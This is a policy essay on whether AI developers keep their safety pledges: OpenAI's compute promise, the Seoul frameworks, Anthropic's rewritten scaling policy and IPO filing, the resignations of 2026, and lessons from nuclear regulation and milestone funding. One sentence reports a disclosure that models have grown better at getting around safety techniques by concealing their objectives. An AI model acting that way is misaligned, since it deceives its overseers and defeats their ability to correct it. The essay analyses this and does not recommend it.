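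The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If the company's supply then tripled, the team's share would fall below 7 per cent. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the computing power over the four years.

Even so, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised allocation. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

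The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check their claims. The company moved some of the researchers to other teams, so it could argue that it still spent computing on the same problem. But it had promised a specific amount of computing without promising to report on it, so the public had to rely on leaks.

ChatGPT was very successful, so disappointment with AI cannot explain what happened. OpenAI needed chips to serve its customers and train new models, and its safety team was competing for the same chips.

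### Pledges to governments

Also in July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and publishing their limitations. The same list of safety commitments included a promise to develop AI to help address society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

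*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

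A low score can mean that a company did not disclose what it had done, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details. Apple also joined a year after the first companies. But the study found that much of the commitments' wording was too vague to show what would count as compliance, and that the government had set up no way to monitor compliance. The scores also cover only some of what companies promised. OpenAI ranked first, but its computing pledge was not among the eight commitments.

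At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each company would publish a safety framework defining which risks it considered intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores measure the frameworks' quality rather than strict compliance with the Seoul promise, much of which a company could satisfy by publishing a weak framework. Most of the frameworks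 did not say clearly what would make the company stop.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). If a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to put a matching set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

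Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three, saying that the shorter interval had led to frequent tests rather than good ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to stop, and activated ASL-3 that same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers did not call for such protection. That may be correct, but changing the standard just before having to meet it will attract suspicion.

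These changes left the main commitment in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar safeguards.

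### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back dangerous models | Required until safeguards made the risk acceptable | Required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
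| Safeguards against basic chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | Kept at the same strength or higher |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required, but largely undefined | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
| Published goals | None of this kind | A "roadmap" of goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Reports on risk | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | A full risk report every three to six months |
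| Outside review | Advice from experts | Published review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information |
| Staff complaints | Confidential reporting | Kept |

Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety. In either case, the commitment requires Anthropic to wait until it meets a high standard of safety itself. But the most likely situation is that Anthropic has close competitors and some of them are careless. The commitment does not require it to wait in that case, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

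The change also seems to conflict with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul, because that commitment contained no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that it has not broken the commitment because it still judges its models' risks acceptable.

Anthropic's new policy also makes promised benefits a formal part of safety decisions. The old test was whether safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic must now explain in each risk report whether "corresponding benefits" justify the risks. A company that expects to end cancer within ten years could justify far more risk than one that expects to reduce paperwork. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used a medical forecast in this way, but the policy does not specify how certain a benefit must be before it counts.

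In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's old policy with producing somewhat stronger safeguards and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he thinks Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

### A promise lapsed, rivals caught up or the rule could not work

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It wrote that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. It added that governments had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and that one company might be unable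 to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the world's most capable state hackers. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

The weakest explanation for the end of Anthropic's pause commitment is that it simply lapsed. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Investors valued it at about $380 billion in the month it dropped the commitment. The blog's title suggests that Anthropic gave up the pledge when keeping it became expensive. The dates fit that explanation but do not rule out the company's own reasons.

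The claim that the old rule was unworkable is partly convincing, because unclear tests are a real problem for a policy built on thresholds. But Anthropic had already dealt with that problem by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure, and it reports that ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost. And a developer can always obey a rule to stop when safeguards are missing. The rule was "unworkable" only in the sense that Anthropic thought stopping alone would sacrifice too much or do more harm than good.

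Competition explains the new wording best. Anthropic kept its duty to delay only where a delay would not give the lead to a less careful rival. It argues that if a responsible developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument and differs from simple greed, but every company in a race can make it. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before anyone could see whether it would honor it.

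Anthropic removed its strictest rule while saying that the dangers were growing. Experience with earlier technologies would not have led us to expect this. Gene therapy's overseers, for example, tightened their rules after a death and relaxed them once the treatments had a long record and many of the feared dangers had not appeared.

### The new policy's first tests

Within nine months, the rewritten policy faced a test of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

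METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then reviewed the report with access to confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

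On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, because of what it expected from future models. Its policy calls for closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, ambitious security research, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, none of which requires a pause. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, but required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic removed that requirement shortly before the announcement. It also changed the definition of the threshold, so nobody can be sure the old rule would have stopped the company.

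Other results are more encouraging. METR's disagreement became public, which would not have happened under a purely internal process. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal about three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. A company can evidently work hard on a non-binding goal, but it is less clear what happens when a goal would delay a product.

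### The resignations of 2026

Some employees concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so people who broadly agree about the danger can disagree about working for a developer.

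David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more about daily practice. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches before he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October. He wrote that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as its systems became more capable (extracts in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that he wanted OpenAI to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

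OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had recently delayed a model's release over safety concerns, which is some evidence for this. The delay also shows that a developer can still hold back a model when no law requires it. But catching one problem does not answer Robinson's complaint that OpenAI relies on noticing problems in time.

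Amodei defended Anthropic's approach that November. He wrote that the company had several times given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. Anthropic had also voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. This goes beyond what the 2023 policy required, so not every change to Anthropic's commitments has weakened them.

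Departing employees know more than outsiders, but those who write essays are not a random sample, because satisfied employees rarely write them. Robinson and Coxon give little support to the idea that safety work weakened because the promised benefits of AI were fading. Robinson blamed rapid success, and Coxon feared that AI would become too powerful.

### What a stock market listing adds

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it took on duties that it cannot revise by itself. Public companies must disclose important risks, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. These risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and harm that may be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. Anthropic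 also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

These duties quickly led to disclosures. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Eight days after that, it disclosed that it had met its research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors' lawyers may have done more than the safety policy to make the news public. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and although it requires Anthropic to describe a danger, it doesn't require the company to reduce it.

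The listing also increases pressure for profit, though shareholders have little direct power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. An independent trust can choose most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

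Experts said the arrangement gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A board's formal power may not be enough to control a company. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors objected (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Employees who own valuable shares have a personal reason to resist a costly pause.

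Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would last if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Anthropic's spending commitments make this a practical question. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. Anthropic expects its revenue to grow well beyond that rate, so it needs new models that customers will pay for.

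### Money under strain

Investors became more nervous about AI in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the 5 November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

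But the money had not run out. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs from its listing and a private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The autumn therefore shows how AI companies behave when investors are anxious, but gives little evidence of how they would behave in a collapse. No leading developer is known to have cut its safety work because share prices fell.

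Character.AI, a much smaller company, did fail, announcing its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company let people talk to invented characters, was once worth over $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

Character.AI's bankruptcy gave creditors a possible reason to sell users' private conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the officials' objection. In early December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

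Children's data got more protection than adults' while public officials were pressing the court. The officials may not have caused the difference, since a buyer might not want the legal risk of holding children's data. In a bankruptcy, families with claims over a death usually have to share what is left with other creditors. Even if a company's duty to users survives its failure, there may not be enough money to fulfil it.

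### When the cures fail and the capabilities arrive

When nanotechnology fell short of its promise, much of the danger people had feared went away too. The most frightening possibility, machines that copied themselves out of control, would have needed the same breakthroughs as the machines that were supposed to transform manufacturing. Ordinary nanoparticles still needed safety testing.

AI's gravest risks depend on what the models can do. A model that can plan research, write software and work for days without help is more dangerous if misused, and harder to control, even if every drug it designs fails in Phase II trials. Developers have kept many of their promises about capability, while the promised cures are years away at best. If the medical promises fail and capabilities keep improving, governments will face more danger with less benefit to offset it.

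Disappointment with AI medicine would therefore be a poor reason to relax oversight, but it could easily have that effect if politicians decided that a technology that had failed to cure cancer was overrated in general. Disappointment with capabilities would be different, because if models stopped improving, some of the gravest risks would stop growing. Even then, criminals and careless users would still have access to the existing models.

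### What a long downturn could do

No leading AI developer has been through a long downturn, so its effect on safety teams can only be inferred. Companies short of money would probably protect the safety work that customers pay for, such as making models reliable and hard to misuse. They would be less likely to protect research on the dangers of future models, which brings in little revenue and uses expensive chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently could not get the computing power it was promised even during a boom, and a similar team would be unlikely to do better in a downturn.

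The history of fuel cells suggests that permanent staff and long-term budgets would help AI safety work survive. Few AI safety commitments have that protection. Anthropic says it will try not to lower its roadmap goals just because it cannot meet them, but it remains free to change them. California's SB 53 would still apply to a company with less money, but that company could write a less ambitious safety plan.

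Money for outside safety work could shrink just as companies cut their own safety teams. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The value of both pledges depends largely on the share price, so any safety organisation that came to rely on them would lose income if the price fell.

A downturn could also reduce the danger. Companies that bought fewer chips would probably train powerful models more slowly, which would give researchers and governments more time. But a company close to failure might release a model early to bring in revenue, and its rivals might feel they had to respond.

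A frontier developer's bankruptcy might be the worst case for safety. The developer's model weights would be among its most valuable assets, and the highest bidder might have no safety team. The officials who objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats knew what they were trying to protect, but a court selling a frontier model would need experts to judge whether the buyer could keep it secure.

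## How can governments hold promise-makers to account?

Governments can decide in advance what will happen to public money and safety rules if a promised benefit, such as a cure, does not arrive. They can pay in stages, fund safety work separately, enforce the laws against misleading investors and customers, and examine promises before funding them. These tools work best on precise, written promises, which frontier AI developers seldom make.

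### Paying for results in stages

Under milestone funding, a government pays part of a grant each time the recipient reaches an agreed result, and stops paying if the recipient misses one. In 2006 NASA offered $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler to develop spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. Kistler could not raise the private money that one milestone required, so NASA ended the agreement a year later, having paid about $32 million. It then funded Orbital Sciences instead. SpaceX and Orbital both reached the station, though SpaceX was more than two years late. NASA was probably right to be patient, but milestones don't hold recipients to account if the funder always extends the deadlines.

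The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the Genesis Mission to set goals that Congress can check. The Energy Department listed 26 challenges for the mission before the White House announced its 18. A few of the 26 include numbers. The nuclear power challenge, for example, aims to deliver reactors at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half. The fusion challenge aims to shorten "innovation cycles" but gives no figure.

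The institute recommends choosing fewer challenges and defining a measurable outcome for each. It says Congress should then provide more money and require progress reports. The institute mentions milestone-based contracts as one option, but does not propose that Congress release the mission's money in stages. The Energy Department has experience with staged funding. In 2023 it chose eight fusion companies to share $46 million, which they would receive only after meeting agreed milestones.

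The main obstacle is political. The department has 17 national laboratories, and dropping a challenge could cost one of them money, so the Institute for Progress expects members of Congress from the affected states to object. A long list of goals wins a programme more supporters but makes it harder to judge.

The mission's aim of doubling scientific productivity within a decade is too vague to tie payments to. A grant for one AI tool that finds patients for clinical trials could set a much more precise target. The table gives an invented example.

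| Part of the agreement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Vague promise | AI will speed up medical research |
| Measure | In 60 similar trials, half of them chosen at random to use the tool, the median recruitment time is at least a third shorter with it |
| Safeguard | No more patients drop out than in the other trials |
| Date | 31 December 2030 |
| Judge | A research body that the developer does not pay |
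| Consequence | If the tool succeeds, the agency pays the last $40 million of a $100 million grant; if not, it offers that money to other applicants |

Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, so cutting it by a third would bring it down to about 11. The trials are chosen at random because recruitment might speed up for other reasons. The safeguard is meant to stop a company from meeting the target by enrolling patients who are unlikely to stay.

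Milestones suit engineering better than basic research, where nobody can predict what an experiment will find. For this reason, the institute wants the department to keep funding small exploratory projects. Milestones are also much less effective if companies get the reward before meeting them. For instance, companies that could already sell a drug under accelerated approval often finished their confirmatory trials late.

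### The Atomic Energy Commission

A funder can include safety tests among its milestones, but the same officials may have to choose between enforcing safety and keeping the programme on schedule. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic example. A 1954 law required it to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from radiation, while it continued to make nuclear weapons. The arguments for atomic power resembled those now made for frontier AI. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had told the Senate in 1945 that atomic power "can cure as well as kill", and officials later warned that America might lose a nuclear power race to the Soviet Union.

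*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that the US Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) duties to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety proved incompatible within one agency. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power's benefit to mankind at birth. The next year, the AEC let a group of electricity companies start building an experimental reactor in Michigan despite its own safety advisers' reservations. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

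The conflict also affected funding for safety research. By the mid-1960s companies were designing reactors so large that their fuel could melt if a cooling pipe broke, even after the nuclear reaction had stopped. The companies proposed emergency cooling systems, but nobody had tested these at full scale. In 1963 a contractor in Idaho had begun a $19.4 million project to build a small reactor, cut off its coolant and record what happened. The contractor planned to run the test in the winter of 1968.

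The AEC's safety regulators needed the results but had no research budget of their own. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, controlled the project. He halted it to impose stricter quality standards, and he thought studying an accident was a waste of money if good engineering could prevent it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), the AEC then held back money that Congress had already approved for the test. The history also reports that some people suspected Shaw of using the money for the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it consumes. The Physics Today opinion article *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* argues that his concentration on the breeder had lasting consequences for safety.

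Meanwhile, the AEC kept licensing large reactors. When small-scale experiments cast doubt on emergency cooling, it hurriedly issued interim rules in June 1971. The public hearings that followed took up 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules. By then, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation, according to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The new NRC took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over energy research.

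Separation had given the NRC its own budget and research office, and the Idaho reactor ran its first nuclear test of a coolant loss in December 1978, ten years late. Three months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many of its staff and habits from the AEC.

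Separating regulation from promotion can also make a regulator too cautious, because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC has been too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A legislature can therefore restore some concern for promotion without merging the agencies again.

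### Separate budgets for AI safety

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes the American AI industry. Britain's AI Security Institute also belongs to the department that promotes AI. Neither body has the AEC's licensing power, so neither can approve a dangerous model, but both depend on politicians who want the industry to grow.

How a government funds safety work determines what happens to that work when enthusiasm for AI fades. Suppose a $1 billion AI programme reserves 5 per cent for safety, as the genome programme does for ELSI research. Cutting the programme by 40 per cent would reduce safety funding from $50 million to $30 million. If safety had its own $50 million budget, the same cut would not affect it. But a small separate budget is easy to cancel because it has few defenders.

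Governments could also fund AI testing with a fee on training very large models. The NRC now recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so it depends less on yearly decisions in Congress. If companies trained fewer models, the fee would raise less money, but there would also be fewer new models to test. The regulator would still need a reserve for checking models already in use, and a rule to stop companies from withholding fees when they dislike its findings.

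### Forecasts, opinions and false statements

Promises to investors fall under securities law, which is more lenient about forecasts than about statements of fact. The main protection, dating from 1995, is the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. It covers forecasts by companies that already file public reports. An investor who sues over such a forecast will lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the government can still bring a case. The lawyer Doug Greene, quoted in *Projections* (2022), considers it weaker than companies believe, because some judges dislike it and find ways around it.

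The safe harbour excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, when investors have the least experience of a company. Amodei's medical forecast in Anthropic's investor video therefore fell outside it. The forecast is subject to the ordinary rules, which still distinguish an opinion from a false statement of fact, and is not unlawful merely because the safe harbour does not cover it.

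The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The court ruled that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but it described other ways an opinion can create liability. The table applies the court's reasoning to an imaginary AI company.

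| What the company tells investors | The truth | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Our drug passed Phase II" | It did not | False statement of fact |
| "I believe we will end Alzheimer's by 2036" | The speaker believes it, but the disease remains | Not false merely because it was wrong |
| The same | The speaker privately expects to fail | False statement about the speaker's own belief |
| "I believe we will end Alzheimer's because our drug passed Phase II" | The drug failed | Opinion containing a false fact |
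| "I believe we will end Alzheimer's by 2036" | The company never looked into how long trials take | Possibly misleading, if investors would assume it had |

The ruling concerned the document that a company files before selling shares. Other provisions cover videos and speeches, though courts have often applied similar reasoning to them. Amodei introduced his forecast with "I think", and he has made similar predictions since 2024, so there is no obvious reason to doubt that he believes it. Securities law is therefore unlikely to punish anyone merely because cancer still exists in 2036.

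Regulators are also trying to make listings easier. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US markets, proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. It also proposed giving every newly listed company at least five years before the full disclosure rules apply, according to Dunshee (2026). Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman would welcome looser limits on what companies may say before a listing. If adopted, these changes would leave investors with fewer official documents to compare with a company's promises.

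### Enforcement over AI claims

Most American cases about exaggerated AI claims concern what a product could already do. In 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over their claims to use AI. They paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Prosecutors have also charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were placing the orders by hand. He has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first of this kind to head for trial instead of a settlement. It also reports that investors filed 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from 7 in 2023.

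One recent case did concern forecasts. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announces a settlement with a start-up that has no connection to the Genesis Mission. The SEC alleged that the company had projected as much as $250 million in revenue by 2024 without any reasonable basis. The company and its founder did not admit the allegations, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000. The 
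case is a warning about careless forecasts, but the payment was only roughly 2 per cent of the $5.3 million the company had raised.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces advertising law, which requires companies to have evidence for what they tell customers. It obtained an $18 million judgment in a settlement with the start-up Air AI over claims about how much buyers would earn. But CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000, because they cannot afford more.

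The FTC has become less willing to restrict AI tools because of how people might misuse them. In December 2025, the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. It relied on its chairman's earlier warning about "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", which closely resembles Libby's warning about nuclear power 70 years before.

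Securities law protects investors and advertising law protects customers, so neither gives a government much help with promises made to it. If a developer offers a president cures in return for land and electricity, and the cures fail to appear, the state has no remedy unless it wrote one into the agreement.

### Examining a promise before funding it

Researchers have developed several ways to question the promises made about a technology before money and reputations depend on them. Constructive technology assessment began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, and one of its founders was Arie Rip, who helped describe the promise-requirement cycle. In this method, organisers convene developers, users, regulators and critics while the design can still change, and ask them to work through several possible futures. Anticipatory governance, which David Guston and colleagues developed at Arizona State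 University, combines such exercises with public discussion and places social scientists in laboratories. Under responsible innovation, funders and researchers are expected to ask what a project is for as well as what its risks are, and to change course if the answers are poor.

The best-known test of responsible innovation came in Britain in 2011. Researchers wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up. The experiment was almost harmless, but it was a step towards spraying particles much higher in the atmosphere to cool the planet. Their funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, asked an independent panel to review the plan first. The panel was satisfied about safety and legality, but wanted more work on how people might use the technology and what the public thought of it. The council postponed the experiment, and the researchers cancelled it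 in 2012.

The review clearly delayed a decision, which few exercises of this kind have done. It is less clear whether the review caused the cancellation, because the project's leader also cited a dispute over a patent application and the lack of international rules.

Earlier, in 2008, the same council asked members of the public to discuss possible uses of nanotechnology in health care before it chose what to fund. The participants were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically, and the council gave that idea a low priority.

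Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Workshop participants often report learning something, but organisers can rarely show that a budget or design changed as a result. Many evaluations also come from supporters of the method. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of its research programme from 2014 to 2020, then dropped it as a separate theme in the next programme. Assessment seems to matter most when the assessors report to someone who can withhold money, as they did in Britain.

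For a medical AI programme, such a panel could ask which stage of drug development the new model would shorten, who could afford the treatments, and what the same money would achieve if spent on more clinical trials. The panel would need some members who run trials.

### Would strict accountability reward vagueness?

Holding people to their promises may lead them to make vaguer ones. Altman's predictions are already much harder to check than Amodei's, and if only checkable promises have consequences, other company leaders will learn to make predictions like Altman's. Ambitious scientists may also choose easy targets to avoid the consequences of missing harder ones.

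Securities law may already have this effect. Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that excluding public offerings from the safe harbour stops managers from making nearly all public projections, which hurts reasonable investors. Anthropic's video suggests that fear of lawsuits may stop a company from publishing a revenue forecast that investors could use, but not from predicting the end of a disease.

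The best reply is that governments should fund only promises specific enough to test, rather than punish failure. Anyone could still make a bold forecast, but one too vague to fail would earn no public money. An honest team that missed a milestone would lose its next payment but would not have to return the last one or pay a fine.

Paying in stages can make ambitious projects cheaper to fund. Suppose a government backs ten long shots that would cost $100 million each to complete. If it pays everything at the start, it spends $1 billion. If it instead pays each team $10 million for a first stage and only three succeed, it spends $100 million on that stage and $270 million on finishing those three projects. It could use the $630 million it saved to try many more ideas. This works only if first-stage results help predict the final result, which Phase I drug trial results often do not.

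The reply is weaker for support other than grants. A president can speed up a permit because of a vague promise, and the government then has no later payment to withhold. Governments can still attach safety duties to such support, as Biden's order on federal land did. These duties can depend on what a company's models can do, so they would apply whether or not the models led to any cures.
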